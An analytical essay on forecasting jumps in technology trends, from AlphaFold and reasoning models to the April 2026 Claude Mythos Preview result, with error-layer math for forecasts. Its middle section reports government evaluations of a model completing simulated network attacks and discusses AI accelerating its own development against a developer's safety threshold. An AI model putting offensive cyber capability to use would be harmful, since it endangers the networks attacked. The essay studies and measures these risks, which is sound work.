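| 2018 (first AlphaFold) | More than 66 | 65.7 |
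| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 92.4 | 87.0 |

The size of the 2020 jump depends on which part of this record a forecaster extends. Between 1994 and 2016 the overall median rose by 0.6 points a year, which gives a forecast of 62 for 2020. AlphaFold 2 scored 30 points higher, equal to 51 years of progress at that rate. A fit that starts in 2002 is flat, so it would never reach AlphaFold 2's score.

The results differ for the hardest proteins, whose average score rose by 6.4 points a year between 2016 and 2018. Extending that line gives 78.5 for 2020, and AlphaFold 2 was only 16 months ahead of it. Using the odds instead of the percentage, to allow for the ceiling at 100, puts it 2.7 years ahead. However, the line is based on only two points. The 2016 and 2018 figures are also averages of the best models from any team, while AlphaFold 2's 2020 figure is its own median.

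AlQuraishi made a forecast of this kind in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He calculated that the first AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times that of a typical round between 2012 and 2016. If the faster trend continued, the average score would reach about 85 by 2022, but he saw no real reason to expect that without new ideas. Privately, he did not expect scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s, so AlphaFold 2 came about eight years earlier than he expected.

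The rest of the field stayed close to his forecast. He had expected a typical error of 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) by 2022, and the second-best team was roughly on course for that. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues add that the best fully automatic programs in 2020 did about as well as the best teams of any kind in 2018. Another team beat AlphaFold 2 on only four of the 96 test proteins.

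A contest held every two years can also make progress look more sudden than it was. Even if DeepMind had improved its system steadily between contests, the results would still show a single jump.

### What came from language processing and what from biology

Researchers proposed the older, biological idea in 1994. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other more likely, so comparing related proteins from many species can reveal which pairs touch. From 2000 to 2014, the precision of predictions about which pairs touch stayed at around 20%, even though an enormous number of new sequences became available. Better statistical methods raised it to 47% in 2016, and convolutional neural networks, which are also used in image recognition, raised it to 70% in 2018.

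The first AlphaFold belonged to this line of work. It predicted a range of likely distances for each pair of amino acids, then searched for the shape that best fitted those distances. The academic researcher Jinbo Xu had published a similar distance-based method a few weeks before the 2018 results came out. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's gain came from a few simple ideas and the rest from skilful engineering.

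For AlphaFold 2 in 2020, DeepMind replaced the convolutions with attention. A convolution mainly combines information from neighbouring positions, but amino acids far apart on the chain can end up touching. Attention lets a network learn which positions matter to each other at any distance. In 2017 Google researchers had built the transformer, which relies on attention, for machine translation, because the meaning of a word can depend on one much earlier in the sentence.

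AlphaFold 2 applied attention directly to the related protein sequences, whereas earlier programs first reduced them to statistics about pairs. According to AlQuraishi, the network estimated the distances, used the estimate to select which sequences to examine next, and repeated this many times.

The other changes owed less to language processing. AlphaFold 2 produced the three-dimensional shape directly, had some facts about chemical bonds built in, and estimated its own error at each position. AlQuraishi and a second group had already built networks that went straight from sequence to shape, though neither could compete with the leading methods. The slides that DeepMind (2020) presented at the contest also show that the system used a transformer adapted to three-dimensional positions and took up to four known structures of similar proteins as a starting point. Attention was an important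 import, but the system applied it to decades of biological data and combined it with ideas from within the field, so nobody could have predicted its effect on proteins from its effect on translation.

Specialists were also wrong about where progress would stop. CASP introduced a category for refining models in 2008, on the assumption that learning from data could go only so far and that placing every atom would require simulating the physics. AlQuraishi had thought much the same. Energy modellers made a similar assumption when they set floor costs for solar power. The specialists' belief would have led a careful forecaster to put too little probability on a score above 90.

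The precision of predicted contacts rose before the first AlphaFold's gain in 2018, but it did not improve between 2018 and 2020, so it could not have been used to anticipate AlphaFold 2. Precision probably stalled because researchers were putting their effort into predicting distances.

Forecasting became easier once the method had worked. In 2021, after a contest round with little progress on complexes of several proteins, Kryshtafovych and colleagues predicted that deep learning would probably succeed on them next. In the 2022 contest, the main score for contacts between proteins in a complex almost doubled.

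### Teaching language models to work through problems

DeepMind used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to train programs on Atari video games and then to train AlphaGo. Language models instead learned by predicting the next token in huge amounts of text, during a stage called pretraining.

By the end of 2022 the main ingredients of a reasoning model were public. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train a language model, InstructGPT, with rewards based on which answers people preferred. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had shown that large models solve more problems when the prompt contains examples with the steps written out. The STaR method had a model write out its reasoning, trained it on the attempts that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle.

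Reasoning models combine these ideas. The model writes many attempts at a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over many problems, the model learns to write long solutions, checking its steps and going back when one fails. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

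The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem only once in a thousand attempts, that chance is below 2%, so there is almost never a success to reward. Pretraining therefore first had to make language models good enough to solve some hard problems. That is probably one reason the technique changed language models only eight years after it had been used to master Go, in 2016.

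DeepSeek-R1 started from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3, released a month earlier, but also had reasoning training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a gain equal to about a year of progress among models without reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about 18% more training computation in total than V3. By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only one point more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, well within the margin of error.

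### Looking for a bend in the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They link about 40 benchmarks by assuming that each model has one capability, θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty, b, and a slope, a. The expected score is then

p = σ(a × (θ − b))

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

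Epoch AI looked for a change in how fast scores rose among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, using only the 17 that had set a record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two straight lines that met on that date. The squared errors were smallest with a break on 8 April 2024. Record scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. On a measure of fit that penalises extra constants, the pair of lines was 13.5 times as well supported as a single straight line, and it did better than the single line in 90% of randomly resampled datasets.

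The size and date of the change are uncertain. With 90% confidence, the later rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one, and the break came between March 2023 and August 2024. Applying the method to METR's time horizons gives a break in October 2024 and an acceleration of only 40%.

Breakpoint fitting finds a best break date in any record, including one that accelerates smoothly. Epoch AI compared the bent line with a straight line but not with a smooth curve. Choosing among 5,000 dates also lets the bent line fit noise more easily than the penalty for one extra constant accounts for, so its support is probably somewhat overstated. With only 17 points, the result depends on a few models.

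The requirement that the lines meet can also make the break appear too early. The estimated range for the break ends in August 2024, before any reasoning model had come out, but reasoning models could still have caused it. If the record jumped in September and then rose faster, two lines that must meet could not show the jump, so the fit would reach the higher level by starting the faster rise too early. Epoch AI's later figures allow a check. In September 2024 its line for reasoning models stood at 137.3, about 4.7 points above its line for other models, and was rising 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, well inside the estimated range for the break.

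### Two separate lines

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement. It tested eight curves on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, scored its forecasts for the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process.

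On three of the four measures, the best fit was two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. This may be because models get only five attempts there and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

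The three measures that accelerated are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. All depend heavily on mathematics or programming, and the index and the mathematics score share some benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also needs answers that can be checked, and computers can check them in these subjects. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other subjects.

This test guards only partly against hindsight. A forecaster in August 2024 could not have fitted a line for reasoning models, because none existed. The division between reasoning models and earlier ones is also blurry, because developers started using more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, and Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual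 measures, so the data do not show whether progress changed pace once or has been speeding up throughout. So far, the index itself fits a single change better, since the record of 162.5, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set in June 2026, was almost exactly on the straight line for reasoning models.

A more realistic test uses only the five models that had set records by the summer of 2024, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A line through Epoch AI's current estimates of their scores rises by 2.3 points a year and gives a 90% interval of 125.6 to 132.8 for 12 September. o1-mini scored 136.6.

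Reasoning explains only part of that miss. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, scored 134.3 in October, which was also above its interval. The fitted slope was too low because the record had hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. Epoch AI's own line for non-reasoning models is also fitted to later models and has a wider interval. That interval included o1-mini but not the full o1, which scored 142.7 when OpenAI released it in mid-December, above the upper end of 139.2.

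Ho and colleagues had found in simulations that the index could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, so this is about as fast as we should expect from the method. The index is useful for identifying such a change, but only after it has happened.

### What a forecaster could have known

Each of these methods was public before it changed a trend, as horizontal drilling and water fracturing were before the shale boom, but the delays were much shorter. Attention reached the protein contest three years after machine translation, and o1 appeared about two years after the ingredients of reasoning models were published. Drilling techniques took between one and four decades to reach the Barnett. A list of techniques that might transfer would therefore be more urgent in software, and harder to keep up to date.

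Some people expected each change, at least in outline. DeepMind had won the 2018 contest, so everyone in the field knew a strong laboratory was working on the problem. AlQuraishi even considered whether it could repeat its gain, and thought much of the benefit of its engineering might come only once. For reasoning models, the clearest public hint came from Noam Brown, who had built programs that play poker and Diplomacy. When he joined OpenAI in July 2023, he said he would try to make those methods general, and that success might one day produce language models a thousand times better than GPT-4. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend began when people were saying pretraining had hit a wall. They may have been partly right about pretraining but wrong to conclude that AI progress was slowing.

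The protein case also bears on Christiano's argument that jumps happen where little money is being spent. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other teams together had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but that these were split among many small competing groups. A forecaster who looked only at total spending would have missed that the largest single effort came from a newcomer with unusual resources.

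Nobody could have estimated the size of either effect well. For proteins, experimental error makes a score much above 90 hard to reach, so the most that any method could add to the 2018 result on the hardest proteins was about 25 to 30 points. The timing was harder to predict. AlQuraishi explains that he got it wrong because the path to solving a scientific problem is unknown until someone has solved it, and it might take a year or a century. For reasoning models, Brown's factor of a thousand had no unit that anyone could check. A good estimate needed an experiment like DeepSeek's, which trained the same base model with and without the new method, but the public saw that only after the trend had changed.

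The two records also changed differently. AlphaFold 2 raised the protein score almost to its ceiling in one step. The first reasoning models brought a jump of 4.7 points, about nine months of progress at the old rate, and then a lasting increase in the slope. This pattern is closer to what happened to US gas output. By June 2026 the line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the old line would have been, and the faster slope accounted for more than 13 of those points.

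That slope was hard to estimate at first, even for someone who had spotted the break. Between o1-mini and o1, the record rose at 23 points a year. Extending that rate to June 2026 would have given a score of about 176, which is about 14 points too high.

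## The Claude Mythos Preview result of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected firms and open-source projects because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. The model also scored well above the nearly straight upward line that earlier scores had followed on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. In April nobody could tell whether this was a jump, the start of a steeper slope or a quirk of the measurement, and later evidence has settled only part of the question.

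### How far above the line

The main figures come from the system card, the testing report that Anthropic published with the announcement. The company's index applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match the public ones. To see whether the pace had changed, Anthropic split its record at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, fitted a straight line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

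Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind these ratios. With the split at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the split at Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Two months at 4.28 times the usual pace equals about 8.6 months of ordinary progress.

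That figure is probably too high. The article also reads scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's graph. That gain of eight points is about six months of progress at the old rate, but a slope of 67.4 points a year would give a gain of 11 over the 61 days between the two releases. The steepest slope depends mostly on these two models, so an error of one point in either score would change it by six points a year.

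The ratios also make the uncertainty look larger than it is, because a ratio depends on how short the later period is. Months ahead of the trend are a fairer comparison. Mythos Preview came 4.4 months after Opus 4.5, and progress at 1.86 times the usual pace over that period puts it 3.8 months ahead. The 4.28 ratio over two months puts it 6.6 months ahead. Anthropic later compared Mythos Preview with a single line fitted to its record models up to Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead. The slope ratios differ by a factor of 2.3, but the lead is about four to seven months in all three calculations.

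The Mythos Preview result is tiny by AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate jump, but it was large for this record. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the same line, which Anthropic considered within the usual error.

Mythos Preview's own score was less certain than those of earlier models. The index is most precise when some benchmarks are near the limit of a model's ability, and most of Anthropic's were now easier than that. The company estimated the error by recalculating the index 100 times on random samples of 80% of the benchmarks. It also recalculated the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it appeared. Anthropic still found an upward bend, but its size varied a lot with the choice of data and method.

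### The time horizon was on trend

METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. Horizons on METR's revised tasks had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the projected horizon for 7 April is about 15 hours starting from Opus 4.5 and about 19 starting from Opus 4.6. At the slower doubling time of 131 days, fitted to models since 2023, the projections are 11 and 17 hours.

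All four forecasts are inside METR's interval, so there is no clear departure from the existing trend on this measure, but the interval is too wide to rule one out. Relative to the 15-hour forecast, the interval runs from about two and a half months behind the trend to five and a half months ahead, which would just include the five-month lead on Anthropic's index.

METR's upper limit excludes some of the more dramatic interpretations of the result. Forecasting AI Futures, for example, converted 8.6 months of progress into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. METR tested an early version of the model, so the final one could have done better, but a true horizon of 87 hours would have been hard to reconcile with METR's data.

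The 80% time horizon provides a separate check because it is less affected by the shortage of long tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) fitted the trend in METR's 80% horizons since the first reasoning models. The doubling time was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it.

### Simulated cyberattacks

The clearest departure was in cybersecurity. AISI had built a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps and, by its estimate, would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

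Completing an attack is a threshold measure, like crossing the Atlantic. The share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to three in ten, while the average number of steps completed rose by about a third. AISI had already found that models got further when they had more tokens, so another model might have finished the attack with more tokens.

Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack, in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar skills. Sempere measured the *Great Eastern*'s lead by how long rivals took to catch up, and by that measure Mythos Preview's first result was only a few weeks ahead. A later version of the model then widened the gap. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports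 that this version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and was the first model to finish an attack on a second network. AISI's later figure for GPT-5.5 on the first network was three in ten.

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that they doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin. The size of the margin is hard to estimate because Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. The longest task takes people 12 hours, so the test had no tasks hard enough to show where the model starts to fail.

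Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly avoids that problem by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. It places the April version of Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in the ability to find new weaknesses. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, which looks like a sudden jump. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free usage to organisations searching for such flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet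 software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

| Measure | Result for Mythos Preview | Distance ahead of the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, split at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times the earlier slope | 3.8 months |
| Anthropic's index, line fitted up to Opus 4.6 | 5.8 points above the line | 5 months |
| Anthropic's index, split at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times the earlier slope | 6.6 months |
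| METR's 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | About zero (2.5 months behind to 5.5 ahead) |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Above the line | 7 months (3 to 13) |

The measures are more consistent with one another than the headlines were. A lead of about four to five months fits every row of the table, although METR's estimate fits equally well with no lead.

### Training, benchmarks and dates

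A larger training run is one plausible cause. According to leaked information, Mythos Preview was the first of a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Anthropic had used about 10²⁷ operations to train it, and that bigger or better pretraining explained much of the gain. Forecasting AI Futures points out that 10²⁷ roughly fits the industry's long-run trend in training computation. The run could still have been a big step for Anthropic, whose earlier models may have used less.

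The results for Opus 4.7 fit this explanation. It was released nine days after Mythos Preview but stayed on the old line. If Anthropic had improved all its methods at once, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, although nine days may have been too short for new methods to reach it. Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8, released in late May, did not go beyond Mythos Preview either. A new, larger size of model would produce this pattern, with the larger model ahead and the smaller ones continuing along the old line.

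Benchmark selection could make the lead look bigger or smaller. Anthropic calls this its greatest uncertainty, since a different but reasonable set of benchmarks would give more or less weight to the model's strengths. Developers may also tune their models, even without meaning to, for the tests they run every week. Ramez Naam used an earlier Claude model to convert the score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result, though Forecasting AI Futures suspects mistakes in the conversion. Epoch AI's cyber index, which uses mostly outside benchmarks, also shows a lead, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole lead in cybersecurity.

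A model's lead over the trend line depends on its announcement date as well as its score. Anthropic's line rises by about 1.1 points a month, so each month between finishing a model and announcing it reduces the model's lead by about that much. Mythos Preview went to selected partners without a general release. If Anthropic had announced it only in June, when it released Claude Fable 5, its lead would have been about 3.5 points instead of 5.8. Comparing its lead with those of earlier models is fair only if Anthropic took about as long to announce them, and it did not say how long it took for any of them.

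Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, from the much stronger one that partners received in April. Early comparisons used both, so some people who found the model unremarkable and some who found it alarming were describing different versions.

### Did AI speed up its own development?

The explanation that would matter most to forecasters is a feedback loop, in which each model helps to build the next, because it would make the faster pace last. Anthropic rejected this explanation for Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic withheld the details as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check most of this account.

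Anthropic's other arguments are easier to check. Any AI help would have come from earlier models, so the bend could not be evidence of what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. Several early reports that it had made a major research discovery on its own turned out to be overstated when the company looked into them. An outside tester found that it rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two, but that it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

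In an informal poll with 130 responses, Anthropic's technical staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The poll gave an example answer, which may have influenced the responses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions what the figure means. If having the model were as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as many hours, it should lead to much faster progress.

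How much a productivity gain speeds up progress depends on how progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than fourfold, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of output, the exponent is ln 2 / ln 40, or 0.19, and a fourfold gain in productivity speeds up progress by only 30%. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress 1.75 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.40. At that exponent, doubling the pace takes less than a sixfold gain. The two estimates differ because Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree about how much a shortage of computing power for experiments holds researchers back.

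METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Cotra used to estimate researchers' speed-up, examined the question directly. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

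METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other causes had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, when much of the work on Mythos Preview was presumably under way. This fits Anthropic's account of the April result, and means that the cause of the faster pace may have changed during the year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. A larger training run is therefore a weaker explanation for the year as a whole, though not for one model's result.

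The assessment is the best public evidence, but readers can check little of it because of redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to keep useful information from competitors. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that either the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

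Other estimates of AI's help differ widely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Colleagues at METR disagreed with him. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain by the autumn. That gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6 with the exponent implied by Anthropic's figures, or 2.7 with Greenblatt's exponent. METR's measured 1.9 is between the two.

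Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly the point where AI compresses two years of AI progress into one. In April the company said, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. Cotra reads METR's November report as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it. On a strict count it may not have, because AI's 80% share of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9 is a speed-up of about 1.7, less than the required doubling. But as Cotra summarises the policy, the threshold requires only that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July.

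### What the later models showed

The old line on Anthropic's index rises 13.6 points a year. If Mythos Preview was an outlier, later models should have returned to that line, leaving Anthropic's best models about zero points above it in October 2026. If it was a jump, later models should have improved at the old rate from a higher level, and the gap in October 2026 should have been about six points. If the slope had changed, the gap should have kept growing, reaching about twelve points by then. The twelve-point figure assumes a slope 1.9 times as steep from October 2025.

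That steeper slope would have put a model about six points above the line in early April, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was. So the April result alone was not enough to tell a slope change from a jump. The two Opus models before and after it were close to the old line, which made it harder to tell.

METR's ratio of 1.9 also can't distinguish a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress. If Anthropic had released evenly spaced models that followed the old line until April and a parallel line 5.8 points higher afterwards, a single straight line fitted to that year's models would rise 1.6 times as fast as the old one. That is inside METR's interval, even though the underlying rate would not have changed. Telling the two apart from a fitted slope would require several models from after the jump.

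In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate. He argues that the extra points from newer, unreleased internal models rule this out. Those models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9. They are probably the strongest evidence for a slope change at Anthropic, though nobody outside the company can test them. In September, Anthropic had already estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

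Evidence from outside Anthropic shows less change. Claude Fable 5's record score on Epoch AI's public index in June was still on the trend line for reasoning models. The doubling time in METR's November update was no shorter than METR's estimates from before Mythos Preview.

A forecaster who treated the April result as a new rate of growth in the time horizon would have predicted far too high. Forecasting AI Futures calculated that if the time horizon doubled every month, then by the end of 2026 AI would be completing tasks that take a person more than five years. It called this unlikely and leaned towards treating the April result as an outlier. METR's actual figure in November was about a working week.

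## How to widen a forecast for jumps

A forecaster can make the next forecast before knowing whether a surprising result, such as Claude Mythos Preview's, is a jump, a slope change or a measurement error. The forecast can include each possibility as a separate source of error, and each grows differently with the forecast horizon.

### Layers of error

This example is a forecast of cost ten years ahead for a technology with solar's record, a volatility of 0.15 over 33 yearly changes. The errors below are expressed as variances in the natural logarithm of the cost, so the variances of independent errors can be added.

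Farmer and Lafond's formula gives the first terms in the forecast's variance. Ten years of ordinary noise contribute 10 × 0.15², or 0.225, and uncertainty about the slope adds 0.068. The total is 0.29, which means the forecast typically misses by a factor of 1.7. Autocorrelation, at their preferred θ of 0.63, adds 0.24 over ten years but almost nothing over one year, because it works by making one good year more likely to follow another.

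Slope changes need their own layer because the formula assumes that the true drift never changes. Suppose that each year brings a 2% chance of a lasting change of 0.10 in the drift, up or down, which is enough to double solar's rate of improvement or to stop it. A change that comes k years before the forecast date moves the final logarithm by 0.10 × k, so the added variance is proportional to the sum of the squares of k, which grows roughly as the cube of the horizon. The layer adds 0.08 to the variance at ten years and 0.57 at twenty.

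| Layer | Assumption | Growth with the horizon τ | Variance at 10 years | Variance at 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly noise | Volatility of 0.15 | τ | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Uncertain slope | 33 yearly changes | τ² | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Autocorrelation | θ of 0.63 | Between τ and τ² | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Slope changes | 2% a year, 0.10 either way | About τ³ | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Jumps | 1% a year, tenfold | τ | 0.53 | 1.06 |

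The θ of 0.63 already reflects some breaks in the trends that Farmer and Lafond studied, so adding slope changes and jumps to it counts some of those breaks twice. The example below therefore leaves out autocorrelation and slope changes.

### The jump model

Jumps enter the random walk as an extra term:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t − (J₁ + … + J_N)

N is the number of jumps in year t, usually zero, and each J is the size of one jump in log units. The minus sign is there because a jump lowers the cost. N follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently at a constant average rate, here λ a year. The chance of no jump over τ years is e^(−λτ).

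On average, the jumps lower the logarithm of the cost by λτE[J], and they add λτE[J²] to its variance, where E means the average over all possible jump sizes. The size is squared because the main uncertainty is whether a jump comes, and that uncertainty remains even if every jump is the same size. If the sizes vary, E[J²] equals the square of the average size plus the variance of the sizes, so a few very large jumps can dominate it.

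Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a jump that cuts the cost to a tenth. J is then ln 10, or 2.30, and its square is 5.30. Over ten years, jumps add 0.01 × 10 × 5.30, or 0.53, to the ordinary variance of 0.29, so they account for almost two-thirds of the total of 0.82. Yet the chance of no jump in those ten years is e^(−0.1), or about 90%, and the chance of exactly one is about 9%.

The simplest way to allow for jumps is to raise the bell curve's standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.91, which gives it the right variance but doesn't match the outcomes in this example. The typical miss would be a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.7. In nine decades out of ten, though, the narrow forecast is right, and in most of the others the cost ends up near a tenth of the trend.

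A mixture weights these cases separately, with about 90% on the narrow curve, 9% on the same curve moved down by a factor of ten, and 0.5% on two or more jumps.

| Cost after ten years, relative to the trend | Narrow bell curve | Wider bell curve | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of two | 80% | 56% | 72% |
| A third or less | 2% | 11% | 11% |
| A tenth or less | 0.001% | 0.6% | 5% |
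| Three times or more | 2% | 11% | 2% |

The wider curve understates the probability of ordinary outcomes. It also gives a tenfold fall about a ninth of its true probability and makes a threefold overrun more than five times too likely. It puts too much probability on slow progress because a bell curve can only widen in both directions.

A common rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome. If the jump model is right, the mixture also outscores the wider curve under this rule, by about 0.09 points on average in a decade with no jump and by about one point in a decade with one.

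The mixture's 95% interval runs from a fifteenth of the trend to 2.8 times the trend. A single interval is still a poor summary, because the lower end of the 80% interval is about 28% of the trend, which is between the two groups of outcomes, where few outcomes fall. It is clearer to report the ordinary range and, separately, the chance of a jump and its likely size.

Two jump models with the same variance can also imply jumps of very different size and frequency. An 11% yearly chance of a halving adds as much variance as a 1% yearly chance of a tenfold fall, but it leaves only about a 33% chance of a decade without a halving. As halvings become more common, their sum approaches a bell curve, so the mixture matters most when jumps are rare and large.

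### Choosing the side, the rate and the size

The long tail belongs on the side of faster progress because engineers keep improvements and discard failures. A discovery can cut a cost to a tenth overnight, but a sudden rise of that size is rare because knowledge of the cheaper method rarely disappears. When progress disappoints, it usually stalls, and the layer for slope changes covers stalls. Commodities are an exception. An embargo can raise the price of oil just as suddenly, so a model of oil prices would need jumps in both directions.

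Nobody knows λ well. The surveys of past technologies support a starting range of roughly 0.1% to 1% a year, but that range is for jumps equal to a century of progress. At solar's drift, a tenfold fall equals only 23 years of progress, and jumps of that size are presumably more common. The 1% in the example is therefore an illustration, not an estimate.

The technology's own record provides some evidence about λ. If λ were 1% a year, a 33-year record would contain no jump 72% of the time, so a smooth record is only weak evidence against it. If λ were 5%, only 19% of such records would be smooth. If a jump did occur during the record, as one did in sequencing after 2008, the measured volatility already includes it, and adding it separately as a jump would count it twice.

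Jumps and slope changes also tend to occur together, as they did in the AI Impacts survey. A simulation can allow for this by drawing a new drift at each jump, which lengthens the tail further.

### When the measure fails

All these layers assume that the last point in the record is right and that the next one can still be measured. But the error in the last point alone can be large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's METR time horizon. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.64 in natural logarithms and a variance of 0.41, which is more than the whole ordinary error of the ten-year solar forecast.

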